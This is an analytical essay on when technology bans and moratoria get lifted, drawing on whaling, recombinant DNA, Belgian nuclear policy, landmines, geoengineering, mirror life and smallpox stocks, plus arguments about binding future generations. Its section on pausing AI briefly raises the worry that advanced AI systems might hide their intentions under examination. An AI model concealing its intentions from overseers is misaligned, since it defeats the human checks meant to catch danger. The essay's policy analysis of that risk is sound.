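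The moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments is the best example of a moratorium working as the option argument says it should, but it ended in February 1975, before anyone had shown that the experiments were harmless. The scientists had a way of containing the experiments, which met the second of the committee's two conditions, and they were eager to get on with their work. They also had reason to fear that politicians would impose stricter rules if they did not regulate themselves. The reassuring evidence came later and led to looser guidelines.

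The whaling moratorium had a more elaborate plan for learning whether it could be lifted. Fifteen whaling nations set up the International Whaling Commission in 1946 to regulate their industry, and they required a three-quarters majority to change catch limits. Through the 1960s, the commission ignored its own Scientific Committee and set the limits far too high. Whale numbers fell, campaigns against whaling spread, and states opposed to whaling joined the commission. In 1982, the members voted by 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set every commercial limit to zero from 1986. They planned to reassess the decision after the Scientific Committee reported in 1990 on what catches were sustainable.

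The committee reported that whalers could hunt some stocks sustainably under quotas. The members kept the moratorium anyway, saying they first needed procedures to make sure whalers observed the quotas. The committee's chairman resigned, and the talks on procedures stalled. Herzog and Parson think the opponents' objections were largely moral, although the opponents expressed them as doubts about the committee's methods or about enforcement. If so, no report on whale numbers could have ended their opposition.

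The voting rule is another large part of why the whaling moratorium was very hard to lift. Changing the catch limits took three-quarters of the votes, whether to set them at zero or to raise them again. If all 37 members of 1982 had voted, ten could have kept the moratorium in place forever. Because the same threshold applied in both directions, the moratorium was not entrenched in Posner and Vermeule's sense.

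Some states avoided the International Whaling Commission's ban on commercial whaling. Any member may exempt itself from a decision by objecting within ninety days. Norway objected, and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan also objected but later withdrew its objection. It continued to take whales under an exception for research, then left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

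The two cases differ in who could end the moratorium. The biologists who had stopped work could start again, and they wanted to. The whalers needed the votes of states that had no whaling industry and lost nothing by refusing. Whether the refusal was a mistake depends on more than biology. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill whales for profit will say that commercial whaling was never worth having, so the members were right to keep the moratorium.

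### Permanent bans that ended

Belgium's 2003 law limited each reactor to forty years of operation, according to Climate Change Laws of the World's *Act on nuclear energy for industrial electricity production*. Parliament began making exceptions long before it repealed the law, amending it in 2013 and again in 2015 to keep two of the oldest reactors running for another ten years. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the government began negotiating with the operator to keep the two newest open until 2035. Parliament voted for repeal in May 2025 by 102 to 8, with 31 abstentions, according to the German broadcaster DW. Two of the governing parties had long wanted to scrap the law, according to Belga's *Belgium abandons nuclear exit plans*, and the greens voted against repeal.

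Repeal has not yet brought back much nuclear power. Five of Belgium's seven reactors have closed, two of them after the vote: Tihange 1 in September 2025 and Doel 2 that December. The government now wants to buy all seven, with their staff and liabilities, from the French company Engie. World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026) reports that the two sides missed target dates of 1 October and 4 November 2026 and set a new one of 12 December, but still disagree about the price. Prime Minister Bart De Wever has prepared draft laws to force the sale if the talks fail, according to The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026). The government has also stopped the dismantling of the closed reactors, as Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Atomkraft* notes, which at least preserves what is left of them. Although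 one vote restored the legal option of nuclear power, using that option depends on the sale, on money and on how much of the plants remains.

Countries can also abandon international bans. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty, which outlaws anti-personnel landmines. It has no end date, but a party may withdraw on six months' notice unless it is at war when the notice runs out. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left, with Poland the last to do so on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Ukraine, which is at war, says it has "suspended" the treaty instead, but Canada, the United Nations and legal experts say the treaty does not allow suspension.

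One consequence of the withdrawals is that Finland plans to buy landmines. Overton (2026), in *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines*, warns on behalf of the campaign group Action on Armed Violence that the purchase would endanger civilians and undo decades of humanitarian progress. Onalert's *Νάρκες κατά προσωπικού* (2026) reports that the five governments justified leaving by citing the threat from Russia.

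Even constitutional bans can be challenged. Lithuania's constitution forbids weapons of mass destruction on the country's territory, and amending it takes two-thirds of all members of parliament in two votes at least three months apart. In October 2026, parliament approved the first reading of an amendment to remove the ban, according to Via Baltica's *Lithuania* (2026). The ban still stands, and the proposal may fail.

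The governments that reversed their bans had changed their view of how much they needed the technology. New findings about its dangers played little visible part. Belgium's energy minister defended repeal as a step for the country's economic, environmental and strategic future. No one had found landmines to be safer than people thought in 1997, and Global Rift cites a count of at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants of war in 2025, the most since 2020.

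A war is a kind of information, though, because it can change what reactors or mines are worth to a country without changing how much harm they do. The option argument allows for changes in either. If fertiliser became scarce, the nitrogen microbe would be worth more than 100, and a government could reasonably accept a greater risk to the soil. But a judge who expects research to end a ban should note that these bans ended mainly because the technology was needed.

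### What makes a ban easy or hard to lift

The number of votes needed for repeal is the easiest thing to check, and small differences in the rule can have large effects. In 1988, after ten years of negotiation, the Antarctic Treaty states unanimously adopted a convention that would have allowed mining under strict environmental controls. It could enter into force only if every original party to the treaty ratified it. Environmental groups campaigned for a "world park" instead, and in 1989 Australia and France announced that they would not ratify. Their refusals defeated the convention, and the states then adopted the fifty-year moratorium.

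A low threshold for lifting a ban helps only if the rest of the approval process works. In 1975, US officials lifted a moratorium on federal funding for research on embryos and fetuses, on condition that an Ethics Advisory Board reviewed proposals. The board's charter and funding ran out in 1980, and nobody renewed them, so research that the rules permitted could no longer get the required approval. Anyone judging whether a ban can be lifted should therefore ask which body has to give permission, who funds it, and what happens if it disappears.

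Leaving a ban can be easier than repealing it, because a state may not need anyone else's agreement. The United States insisted that the Antarctic mining moratorium include what Herzog and Parson call a "walk-out" clause. If a proposed amendment to allow mining has not entered into force within three years, any party may withdraw and start mining two years later. Herzog and Parson suspect that a stricter moratorium would not survive the discovery of a really valuable deposit.

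How much choice an exit clause preserves depends on whether the technology spreads. When Finland left the Mine Ban Treaty, it regained the choice of whether to use landmines, but only for itself. With a technology that spreads, such as the nitrogen microbe, an easy exit lets the most eager signatory decide for everyone, and that signatory may be wrong.

Rules for lifting a ban matter only if somebody wants to use them. The World Trade Organization's moratorium on intellectual property complaints began as a five-year compromise, but it suits most members, and they have repeatedly extended it without substantive discussion. People also adapt to a ban, which weakens the demand for lifting it. Britain planned to keep dumping radioactive waste at sea despite the 1983 moratorium, until its seafarers' union refused to handle the cargo. Other countries found other ways to dispose of their waste.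 When the moratorium became a permanent ban in 1993, five states abstained and none voted against, although Britain and France still considered the ban a needless concession to public fears.

A ban that persists because people have found a good substitute may do little harm, since they would gain less by lifting it. Nuclear weapons states, for example, have less reason to test now that they can check their warheads by other means. The survival of such a ban is almost no evidence of whether successors would have lifted it if they had still needed the technology.

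A ban on a new technology can be especially hard to lift, because if it comes early enough, there is no industry to campaign for repeal. Belgium had reactors, an operator and parties that wanted both, whereas nobody would yet earn a living from the nitrogen microbe. But Herzog and Parson think early bans can also be easier to get around, because later techniques can fall outside the wording, as happened with some laws against cloning.

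Finally, a ban is easier to lift if people outside it are still developing or using the technology, because they preserve the skills and produce evidence that people inside the ban can use. When EU governments stopped approving new genetically modified crops in 1999, American farmers were already planting them widely, and Europeans could see the results. Approvals resumed in 2004, after the EU adopted stricter rules and a way around deadlocks between its members. But outside use doesn't guarantee that a ban will be lifted. Nine countries went on blocking the crops in their own territory, even though multiple scientific reviews had found the risks similar to those of conventional crops.

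### How a pause hardens

Few supporters of these moratoria would have predicted how long some would last. The debate about pausing AI has produced the fullest account of how a temporary measure becomes permanent. Critics of a long pause were setting out parts of it by 2023, and Bostrom has since added to it.

A pause can become a lasting ban if lifting it requires proof that nobody can provide. Suppose governments halt the development of advanced AI until somebody proves that a new system is safe. A main worry is that such systems might hide their intentions even under close examination. If no test can rule that out, nobody will meet the condition in six months, and perhaps not in several decades, so the pause continues by default. Bostrom thinks that permitting AI that meets set safety standards might be better in theory than an outright moratorium, but he doubts that regulators could specify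 sensible criteria precisely enough.

The radioactive waste case shows how this can happen without anyone demanding strict proof. An expert panel worked for six years and found no evidence of significant impacts from dumping, but it balanced that finding with general statements about protecting the sea. Both sides could quote its reports, and the moratorium became permanent despite the finding. By contrast, the biologists of 1974 set an achievable condition. They asked for either a better evaluation of the hazard or a way to contain it.

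Ending a pause may itself look dangerous. If a pause stops companies from training new AI systems while chips and algorithms continue to improve, developers will be able to build far more capable systems once the pause ends. People in the field call this an overhang. It grows each year, which makes ending the pause more alarming. Bostrom lists the resulting jump in capability among the dangers of a pause. The earlier critics also concluded that governments that see the jump coming may extend the pause again or lift it only very slowly.

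None of the twelve moratoria really tests this. Antarctica comes closest, because ending the mining moratorium could start a race for minerals. Herzog and Parson interpret the five-year delay in the moratorium's walk-out clause as time to negotiate rules before mining starts. A ban on AI could also shrink the overhang by restricting chips and algorithm research, but that would erode the skills and equipment needed to resume development.

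Stigma can keep a pause in place after the original reason for it has gone. Bostrom thinks a government moratorium is more likely to last too long if it comes from a broad political movement against AI than if officials adopt it on practical grounds, because the movement may make the idea of superintelligence disreputable. The whaling and cloning cases fit this view. Once much of the public regards something as shameful, a politician gains little by pointing out that one objection to it was mistaken.

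Postponement can also become a habit. Bostrom calculates that a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water would have to discount the future by about 50 per cent a minute, if the rate were constant. Nobody discounts anything else so heavily, so people probably give special weight to immediate downsides. They could put off lifting a ban on a risky technology for the same reason, since the danger begins at once and most of the benefits come later.

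Finally, a pause may face no outside pressure to end. Bostrom compares three kinds of pause. If the leading developer pauses development to work on safety, its pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government can hold back every company in one country, and for longer. A worldwide ban leaves no competitor to catch up and no place where anyone could watch the technology in use, so a more effective ban faces less outside pressure to end.

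The same reasoning suggests that a loosely enforced pause would not last. Critics in 2023 argued that any country that broke the pause could become enormously rich, and that a given AI system keeps getting cheaper to train. They pointed to tax havens, which survive even though most governments want them gone. A tight global ban, the kind most likely to become permanent, is therefore also the hardest to set up.

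However, evasion is a poor substitute for lifting a ban, because a covert laboratory or a defecting state goes ahead whether or not anyone has shown the technology to be safe. If bans end only because people break them, they end as readily for disastrous technologies as for good ones, and b rises along with g.

### What the record shows about g

We cannot estimate g from the historical record, because g is the chance that a ban is lifted given that the technology is worth having, and people still disagree about whether most of these technologies are. Recombinant DNA is the clearest case of a ban that was rightly lifted. In three other cases, experts found at least some of the dangers to be smaller than opponents feared. The EU partly lifted its moratorium on new genetically modified crops after about five years, the whaling moratorium stayed, and the ban on dumping became permanent. These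 outcomes count as failures only to someone who thinks the activity was worth having, given its alternatives and the moral objections to it.

Counting how often bans end mixes rightful with wrongful lifting, so it does not solve the problem. Suppose half of all bans on technologies like the microbe end, and each technology has a 0.6 chance of being harmless. Successors who toss a coin would produce that record, but so would careful successors with a g of 0.8 and a b of 0.05. By the earlier formula, a ban is worth −30 if the successors toss a coin and 42 if they are careful.

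Any estimate of g also needs a time period. The biologists took seven months to lift their moratorium, and Belgium took 22 years to repeal its law. At the 4 per cent discount rate used earlier, a 22-year delay would reduce the present value of the microbe's 60 to about 25.

Calling a ban permanent does not make g zero, as Belgium shows, and calling it provisional does not bring g close to 1, as the whalers found. Votes, exits and interests are better evidence than either label. But where changed interests end a ban, as they seem to have done in Belgium and with landmines, the outcome depends only weakly on whether the technology is good or disastrous, because a government that needs it badly enough may lift the ban in either case.

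## Whether anything is learned while a ban holds

Successors who know no more about a technology than the people who banned it cannot lift the ban for the right reason. They cannot tell a harmless nitrogen microbe from a ruinous one, so g, the chance that they rightly lift the ban, equals b, the chance that they wrongly lift it. The quasi-option value is then zero, even if a simple majority could repeal the ban at any time.

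Imperfect evidence can restore some of that value, but only if it is good enough to act on. Suppose successors follow a scientific verdict that is equally reliable whether the microbe is harmless or ruinous. If the verdict is right 80 per cent of the time, g is 0.8 and b is 0.2. At a 0.6 chance that the microbe is harmless, the earlier formula of 60g − 120b makes the ban worth 48 − 24, or 24. If the verdict is right two times in three, the ban is worth 0. If it is less reliable than that, successors would do better to ignore it, so a ban that permits only weak research can be worth no more than one that permits none.

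### Where the information comes from

Some information arrives during a ban no matter what the ban forbids. For example, fertiliser may become scarce, a neighbouring country may become a threat, or chemists may find another way to make the same product. Belgium repealed its ban on reactors after developments of this kind. They mostly change how valuable a technology is and seldom settle how dangerous it is.

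Other information has to come from research, which the ban must permit and somebody must pay for.

The hardest case is information that comes only from using the technology. Experiments in sealed tanks may not reveal what the microbe does to a real field over ten winters. *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions* (Miller and Lad, 1984) and *The quasi-option value of irreversible development* (Freeman, 1984) examine learning that depends on what the planner does. In such cases, a small early step can be the better choice, as Fisher and Krutilla conceded, because development has a quasi-option value of its own.

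Suppose governments could try the microbe on a remote island with a twentieth of the world's farmland, where it would yield a gain of 5 with probability 0.6 or a loss of 15 with probability 0.4. Taken alone, the trial has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 15 = −3. But if the microbe proves harmless, governments can release it everywhere else and gain another 95. This option adds 0.6 × 95 = 57, so the trial is worth 54. A ban that forbids the trial is worth 0 if governments have no other way to learn whether the microbe is harmless.

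The trial is irreversible, since nobody can restore the island's soil, but it is still worthwhile because the damage is confined to the island. If there is a chance e that the microbe escapes and spreads everywhere, the trial is worth 54 − 114e, which is positive as long as e is below about 47 per cent. If worldwide ruin meant a loss of 3,000 instead of 300, the same trial would be worth nothing even with no chance of escape, and a trial a tenth of the size would be worth making only if the chance of escape were below about 4.5 per cent.

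Viscusi (1985) found in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility* that a chance of being unable to reduce a commitment later is a reason to start smaller, while a chance of being unable to increase it is a reason to start larger. The release of a self-spreading microbe can't be scaled back, which favours a very small trial or none.

### Solar geoengineering

According to SRM360, signatories to the proposed non-use agreement on solar geoengineering would restrict deployment and also prohibit outdoor experiments, patents and public funding for research. They would also keep the technology from becoming an established policy option in international bodies. Horton expects a severe chilling effect on research.

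Critics say that such an agreement would withhold knowledge from later generations, who may need it more than we do. A government facing terrible heat in 2060 might use the technology in desperation even though nobody had studied it. If so, a research ban would lower g and could raise b.

The same complaint applies to the bans that legislators have proposed in 37 American states since 2023, by SRM360's count. Many of these bills were inspired by the "chemtrails" conspiracy theory. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* opposes research bans and supports researchers who will responsibly reveal the bad as well as the good. Kushnir (2026) adds in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* that any decision would require measurement tools, and that engineered particles could help scientists build them. Releasing such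 particles outdoors might well count as a forbidden experiment under the non-use agreement.

Supporters of non-use reply that the decisive evidence cannot be gathered safely. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) reports on an article by an international group led by the lawyer Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh. The group argues that any programme able to show the risks were acceptable would impose those same risks. Wolfgang Cramer, an ecologist in the group, says that only full-scale deployment could show how the technology affects the climate and ecosystems. Stopping deployment abruptly would then cause warming to rebound sharply. The group would not restrict general climate and atmospheric research.

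If Cramer is right, no isolated place exists to test the technology's effect on the whole planet, so the non-use agreement prevents less learning than critics suppose. But smaller experiments could answer narrower questions, such as how the particles behave once they are in the air, and a bad enough result might rule the technology out. People who expect it to be dangerous therefore have some reason to want that research done.

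The group also argues that, whatever experiments can show, the main problems are not gaps in knowledge. Wewerinke-Singh says that solar geoengineering would make it easier to keep emitting greenhouse gases. On this view, research could do harm by making a bad option look respectable. A single sensible decision-maker is never worse off for having free information, so this argument relies on a fear that other people will misuse the findings.

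Some proposals fall between the two positions. The United Nations Environment Programme concluded in a May 2026 working paper that the technology is not currently viable, but that further research under global oversight would be prudent. Several proposed moratoria, including those recommended by the Climate Overshoot Commission in 2023 and the European Commission's chief scientific advisers in 2024, would forbid deployment and large experiments but exempt small outdoor ones. Horton thinks such an arrangement could reassure the public that nobody is deploying the technology while letting researchers learn more about it. Wewerinke-Singh's group would not be satisfied, because it opposes all outdoor experiments.

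### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in a left-handed and a right-handed form, but life uses almost exclusively one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) says scientists might be able to in ten to 30 years. The fear is that immune systems and natural predators would fail to recognise it, so it could spread through people, crops and wild ecosystems with little to stop it.

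In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges" that they would not pose extraordinary dangers. The prohibition they propose is therefore conditional on new knowledge. According to CISAC's *Health Policy Forum*, a report from Stanford's security studies centre, scientists who had once proposed making mirror life were now advocating a ban.

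Most proposals since then distinguish mirror organisms from their component molecules. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that mirror molecules are not a focus of concern. Some of them might make longer-lasting drugs, because the body breaks them down less easily. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, ask funders to refuse any project that aims to create mirror bacteria, but would leave work on mirror molecules unrestricted. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for several kinds of dangerous work, including the creation of mirror organisms, but mostly exempts purely computational research.

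A ban on mirror bacteria would sacrifice little even if it were permanent. The main practical use suggested for them is making mirror molecules, which chemists can already make by other means. The quasi-option value of a technology is at most the chance that it is harmless multiplied by its benefit. If the nitrogen microbe's benefit were 2 instead of 100, its quasi-option value would be at most 1.2.

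The permitted research can also test some of the fears. Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies* quotes the chemical biologist Ratmir Derda, who thinks the danger is overblown because the human body can already detect mirror-image sugars. Researchers can study how immune systems respond to mirror molecules without making anything that reproduces. It is harder to learn from these studies whether a whole organism would spread in the wild, and creating one could be irreversible even if it never left the laboratory. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* warns that once a viable organism exists, the knowledge of how to reproduce it could spread quickly.

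The permitted research also makes the forbidden organism easier to create. The United Nations' scientific advisory board, quoted in BBC Science Focus, reported in March 2026 that laboratories had already built several basic mirror parts, including enzymes that copy mirror genetic material. The board thought that further progress could reduce the cost of creating mirror life and allow a wider range of people to attempt it. Some scientists would therefore stop short of building a mirror ribosome, the molecular machine that would make mirror proteins. Cuéllar and colleagues say that researchers have not yet settled where the limits should be, and they warn that some scientists have an interest in protecting their own research.

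In *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’*, Gillum and Daemmrich suggest "evidence gates", scientific milestones chosen in advance that would each trigger a reassessment. Low-risk research would continue between gates, while work on self-replicating systems would face restrictions. This suits a technology whose useful and dangerous research overlap, but it depends on someone noticing each milestone before a laboratory passes it.

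### The smallpox stocks

Governments have kept the last known stocks of smallpox virus partly to learn from them, and there is a dispute over whether to destroy them. In this case, destruction would be the irreversible act. The World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, declared the disease eradicated in 1980 and agreed in 1996 that the remaining stocks, held in the United States and Russia, should be destroyed. According to CIDRAP's *WHA delays decision on smallpox virus destruction*, the assembly had already postponed the timetable four times before it met in 2011.

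In 2011 the World Health Assembly put off the decision on destroying the remaining smallpox virus stocks for three more years. *Russia Can Keep Smallpox* (The Moscow Times, 2011) reports that Iran led the countries that wanted immediate destruction. These countries argued that the virus might fall into the wrong hands and that scientists could develop vaccines and antiviral drugs without it. The United States said that vaccines needed further research. KFF, an American health policy organisation, calls the two camps "destructionists" and "retentionists".

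The stocks were still on the agenda in 2024. PHM's *Smallpox eradication*, a campaign group's briefing, quotes a WHO report in which board members asked for regular inspections of the two laboratories. The report also noted that many countries had used smallpox countermeasures against mpox, a related disease. That use is a benefit of developing the countermeasures, but it does not show that the work required live smallpox virus, a claim Iran disputed.

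Meanwhile, researchers learned to rebuild related viruses. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, cite a case in which Canadian scientists reconstituted an extinct poxvirus. Retentionists can argue that destroying the stocks would no longer remove the threat, so the world still needs the research. Destructionists can answer that if somebody could recreate the virus in an emergency, there is less reason to keep it now. Both are partly right, because synthesis makes destruction less final. Destroying the stocks would improve safety less than it once would have, but it would also sacrifice less knowledge.

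The law could also make giving up the virus harder to reverse. The U.S. Government's 2026 policy prohibits federal funding for reconstituting an eradicated or extinct agent. If the United States gave up its stock while that rule stood, its publicly funded scientists would have no lawful way to get the virus back.

The repeated postponements of destroying the smallpox stocks also show that promising to finish the research first can delay a decision for decades. Each delay had a reasonable justification, since there is nearly always another vaccine to improve. In 2010, an expert group convened by the WHO tried to narrow the remaining research by recommending new ways to test countermeasures, so that the stocks could be destroyed.

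### When the skill disappears

Even if research papers survive a ban, people can lose the ability to use them. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that making an atomic bomb depends on tacit knowledge, which people hold but cannot fully put into writing. Their evidence includes other countries' attempts to copy the first American design, which they describe in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*. In 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union measurements and a detailed description of the bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave the work top priority, but they took four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain took longer still, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb.

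If relearning a technology takes four years, the delay reduces the microbe's value modestly, from 60 to about 51 at a 4 per cent discount rate. Few technologies would get the priority Stalin gave the atomic bomb, however, and a long ban could also disperse the people best able to judge whether lifting it was safe. MacKenzie and Spinardi found that even the most advanced American computer programs for weapon design did not replace human judgement, and that only a few dozen fully experienced designers remained in the United States.

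One reply is that this loss protects people. MacKenzie and Spinardi offer their argument as encouragement for nuclear disarmament, and Ritchie lists the erosion of tacit knowledge as one way to make disarmament harder to reverse. Whether a judge should welcome the erosion depends on the successors. If the erosion halves both g and b, the value of a ban falls from 18 to 9 under the cautious successors described earlier and rises from −12 to −6 under the eager ones.

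But the erosion of skill may not reduce the two chances equally. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that people prepared to take short cuts could still build a crude nuclear device fairly quickly. Skill matters most to people who want a reliable and safe result, so a long ban could obstruct careful users more than reckless ones. It is unclear how far this holds outside nuclear weapons. A ban could preserve some skill by permitting related work, as a ban on mirror biology might by permitting mirror chemistry, but this would also preserve some of the means of misuse.

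### Reading the research clauses

A judge can test the research clauses of a proposed ban with five questions.

1. **What would successors need to know before lifting the ban, and could anyone find it out while the ban holds?** If the answer would come only from the forbidden act, the judge should ask whether a trial could be kept small, and how likely it is to escape.
2. **Does the ban forbid a goal, a method or a result?** A rule against trying to create mirror bacteria permits most of the work that leads up to them. The U.S. Government's policy reaches further, because it also covers research with "a substantial risk" of a listed outcome, whatever the researcher intended.
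3. **Can researchers tell in advance what is allowed?** SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that the American policy is too vaguely worded. A researcher who fails to recognise and report forbidden work can lose federal funding for up to five years, so many may avoid permitted studies that look close to the line. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the microbiologists' society ASM expects the policy to weaken the country's response to future outbreaks.
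4. **Would the permitted research make the ban easier to break?** If so, the ban needs stopping points that somebody monitors.
5. **Who must pay for the research, train the next specialists and consider the results?** If the text names nobody, the research may never happen, or it may produce findings that no one with authority over the ban is obliged to read.

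## Whether one generation may bind the next

Some objections to a permanent ban don't depend on what people later learn about the technology. Suppose scientists in 2080 confirm that the nitrogen microbe is as dangerous as their grandparents feared. The people of 2080 lose nothing by going without it, but they may still object that people now dead made the rule and left them no way to change it. This is the dead-hand objection, and it is much older than any ban on a technology.

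### An argument from 1789

In a letter to James Madison dated 6 September 1789, Thomas Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another, and answered that it does not. He was in Paris, where the French were drafting a constitution. He started from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use property and enjoy what it yields without using it up, so someone who holds an orchard in usufruct may eat the apples but may not cut down the trees.

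Jefferson applied the principle first to public debt. He argued that if a man could burden his land with debts forever, he could spend the income of several later generations, and the land would belong to the dead. A nation, he thought, has no more right to do this than a man has. He therefore limited the term of a valid national debt to the time it would take for most of the adults who had agreed to it to die. From the French naturalist Buffon's table of 23,994 deaths, he calculated that half the people aged 21 or over at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years.

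Jefferson applied the same limit to legislation. He wrote that every law and constitution naturally expires after 19 years, and that enforcing it any longer is "an act of force, and not of right". People now live longer, which would lengthen the term without changing the argument. He thought a later generation could abolish perpetual monopolies in the arts and sciences on this ground, and he suggested that inventors' exclusive rights should last 19 years instead of 14.

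He anticipated the objection that a law doesn't need to expire if people can repeal it. He thought the power to repeal would be equivalent to an expiry date only if a majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction, which no form of government allows. His reasons were that representation is unequal, factions take over public councils, and bribes and private interests lead representatives astray. The whaling moratorium illustrates the problem, because a minority of members could keep it in place.

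After the revolution of 1688, the English Parliament promised its new monarchs that the people and their posterity would submit to them for ever. Edmund Burke argued that the promise still held. In *The Rights of Man* (1791), the pamphleteer Thomas Paine replied that Parliament could act for the people who had elected it, but that no parliament or generation could control posterity "to the end of time". He called "governing beyond the grave" the most ridiculous and insolent of all tyrannies.

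Paine nevertheless accepted old laws. He argued that they stay in force because the living have not repealed them, and he treated that inaction as consent. This defence did not cover the clauses of 1688, because Parliament had declared them unalterable. By this reasoning, a permanent ban is void unless a later parliament can repeal it.

One of Paine's arguments against binding later generations goes too far. He asked what obligation could exist between the dead and the unborn, two "nonentities" who can never meet. If none can, then a generation that ruins the soil does not wrong its distant descendants either, and the objection to binding them becomes much weaker.

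### Silence, renewal and inherited benefits

James Madison replied on 4 February 1790 (*James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*) that he admired the idea but doubted it was practical. He argued that a constitution that lapsed every 19 years would lose the respect that comes with age, breed factions and risk leaving the country without a government. If ordinary laws lapsed too, most property rights would lapse with them. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached, and people who wanted to revive the old rules would struggle violently with people who wanted new ones.

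Madison also argued that the same obstruction that makes bad laws hard to repeal makes good laws hard to renew. If the ban on the microbe expired while parliament was deadlocked over something else, the microbe would become legal even though most members wanted to keep it in the laboratory.

His own solution was to infer assent to a law wherever nobody expressly dissents. Without some such inference, he argued, every new adult would have to approve every law, and even majority rule would fail, because people born later never agreed that a majority could bind them.

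People's silence about a ban is stronger evidence that they accept it when objecting could get it repealed. If a simple majority can repeal the ban on the microbe, sixty years without objections are some evidence that people accept it. But if repeal takes nine tenths of the signatories, the ban would survive even if eight in ten voted to repeal it at every meeting, so its survival wouldn't show that people accept it.

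Madison also argued from inheritance. If the earth is nature's gift to the living, he wrote, their title covers only the earth in its natural state, and they owe something in return for the improvements the dead made and they enjoy. A generation may also borrow to repel an invasion, because its descendants would suffer from a conquest. He required only that the burdens handed down not exceed the benefits, though he thought few nations' debts would pass even that test.

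So far as healthy soil is nature's gift, later people already had a claim to it, and a generation earns little credit for not ruining it. Handing down healthy soil therefore does less to help a ban pass than its supporters may think. A generation earns more credit for what it adds, such as a reliable test of whether the microbe is harmful, or protection against a laboratory that would release it anyway. That protection does resemble repelling an invasion.

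In the earlier example, at a 0.6 chance that the microbe is harmless, an irrevocable ban leaves society 60 better off than release but 60 worse off than a ban that well-informed successors could lift. The people who enact the irrevocable ban can therefore call it a gift compared with release, while critics can call it a burden compared with a ban that could be lifted.

### A wrong that costs nothing

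The political scientist Jörg Tremmel, in *Whose constitution?* (2019), separates two complaints that arguments about the dead hand of the past often mix. The sovereignty concern is that people cannot live under rules they chose themselves, while the forgone-welfare concern is that inherited rules leave them worse off than they need be. Tremmel applies both to constitutions that are very hard to change, and he distinguishes four cases by whether a rule in fact helps people and whether they want to reform it.

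The same four cases arise under an irrevocable ban on the microbe. The table shows what difference irrevocability makes, assuming that successors would lift a revocable ban if they wanted to.

| The microbe is | Successors want to | Effect on welfare | Effect on sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Lift the ban | They lose 100 | The ban overrides their decision |
| Harmless | Keep the ban | None, since they would have kept it anyway | They lack a power they would not have used |
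| Ruinous | Lift the ban | They avoid a loss of 300 | The ban overrides their decision |
| Ruinous | Keep the ban | None | They lack a power they would not have used |

The earlier formula, 60g − 120b, gives the value of a ban that successors can lift. It covers the two cases in which they want to lift it. Someone who cares only about welfare will count the first case against an irrevocable ban and the third in its favour, while someone who cares about sovereignty will count both against it.

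Only the forgone-welfare concern is about option value. If scientists proved that the microbe was ruinous, the quasi-option value of waiting would fall to zero, because no later information could make release worthwhile. The sovereignty concern would remain, so an irrevocable ban could wrong later generations even if it never made them worse off.

It is less clear how serious a wrong this is. Tremmel questions whether a sensible rule reduces the sovereignty of people who are content with it at all, since it only stops them from doing what they don't want to do. On a stricter view, sovereignty is a power, and people can lack a power they would never have used. An adult whose guardian must approve every purchase does not control her own money, even if the guardian always approves.

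The third case, in which successors want to release a ruinous microbe, seems to support overruling them. Tremmel compares it with Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens' song. Unlike Ulysses, successors would be bound by a restraint that somebody else had chosen. But Tremmel suggests that preventing people's mistakes restricts their freedom more than their sovereignty, which he connects with reasonable self-government.

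Someone willing to put a number on sovereignty can add it to the value of any ban that successors can lift. With the eager successors described earlier, such a ban was worth −12 at a 0.6 chance, so it beats an irrevocable ban if their sovereignty is worth more than 12. If the loss from the disaster would be 3,000 instead of 300, the ban is worth −552, and their sovereignty would have to be worth more than 552. People who regard sovereignty as a right will refuse to put a number on it, but they still have to decide whether any danger is large enough to override it.

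### What could make a ban legitimate

One defence of binding later generations is that a rule's legitimacy depends partly on how badly people would fare without it. If a ban is the only thing that stops a laboratory from ruining the world's farmland, it may be justified even though it restricts later voters. Elected politicians also tend to favour benefits that arrive before the next election, so a rule they cannot easily undo may serve later generations better than letting each government decide for itself.

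This defence works best when a ban protects something that later people will almost certainly want. People in 2180 will need to eat, so a rule that protects the soil requires far fewer assumptions about them than one that protects the look of a traditional farm. But even if a rule serves their interests perfectly, that answers only the forgone-welfare concern, because they still had no say in the rule.

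How governments adopt a ban matters for a similar reason. A ban that citizens debated at length and approved in a referendum has a better claim to respect than one that parliament rushed through in an afternoon. A later minister who finds the ban inconvenient may have less standing to decide its future than the public that approved it. But the public of a later century will have had no part in the debate, and it is awkward to act on behalf of future generations by taking a decision away from them.

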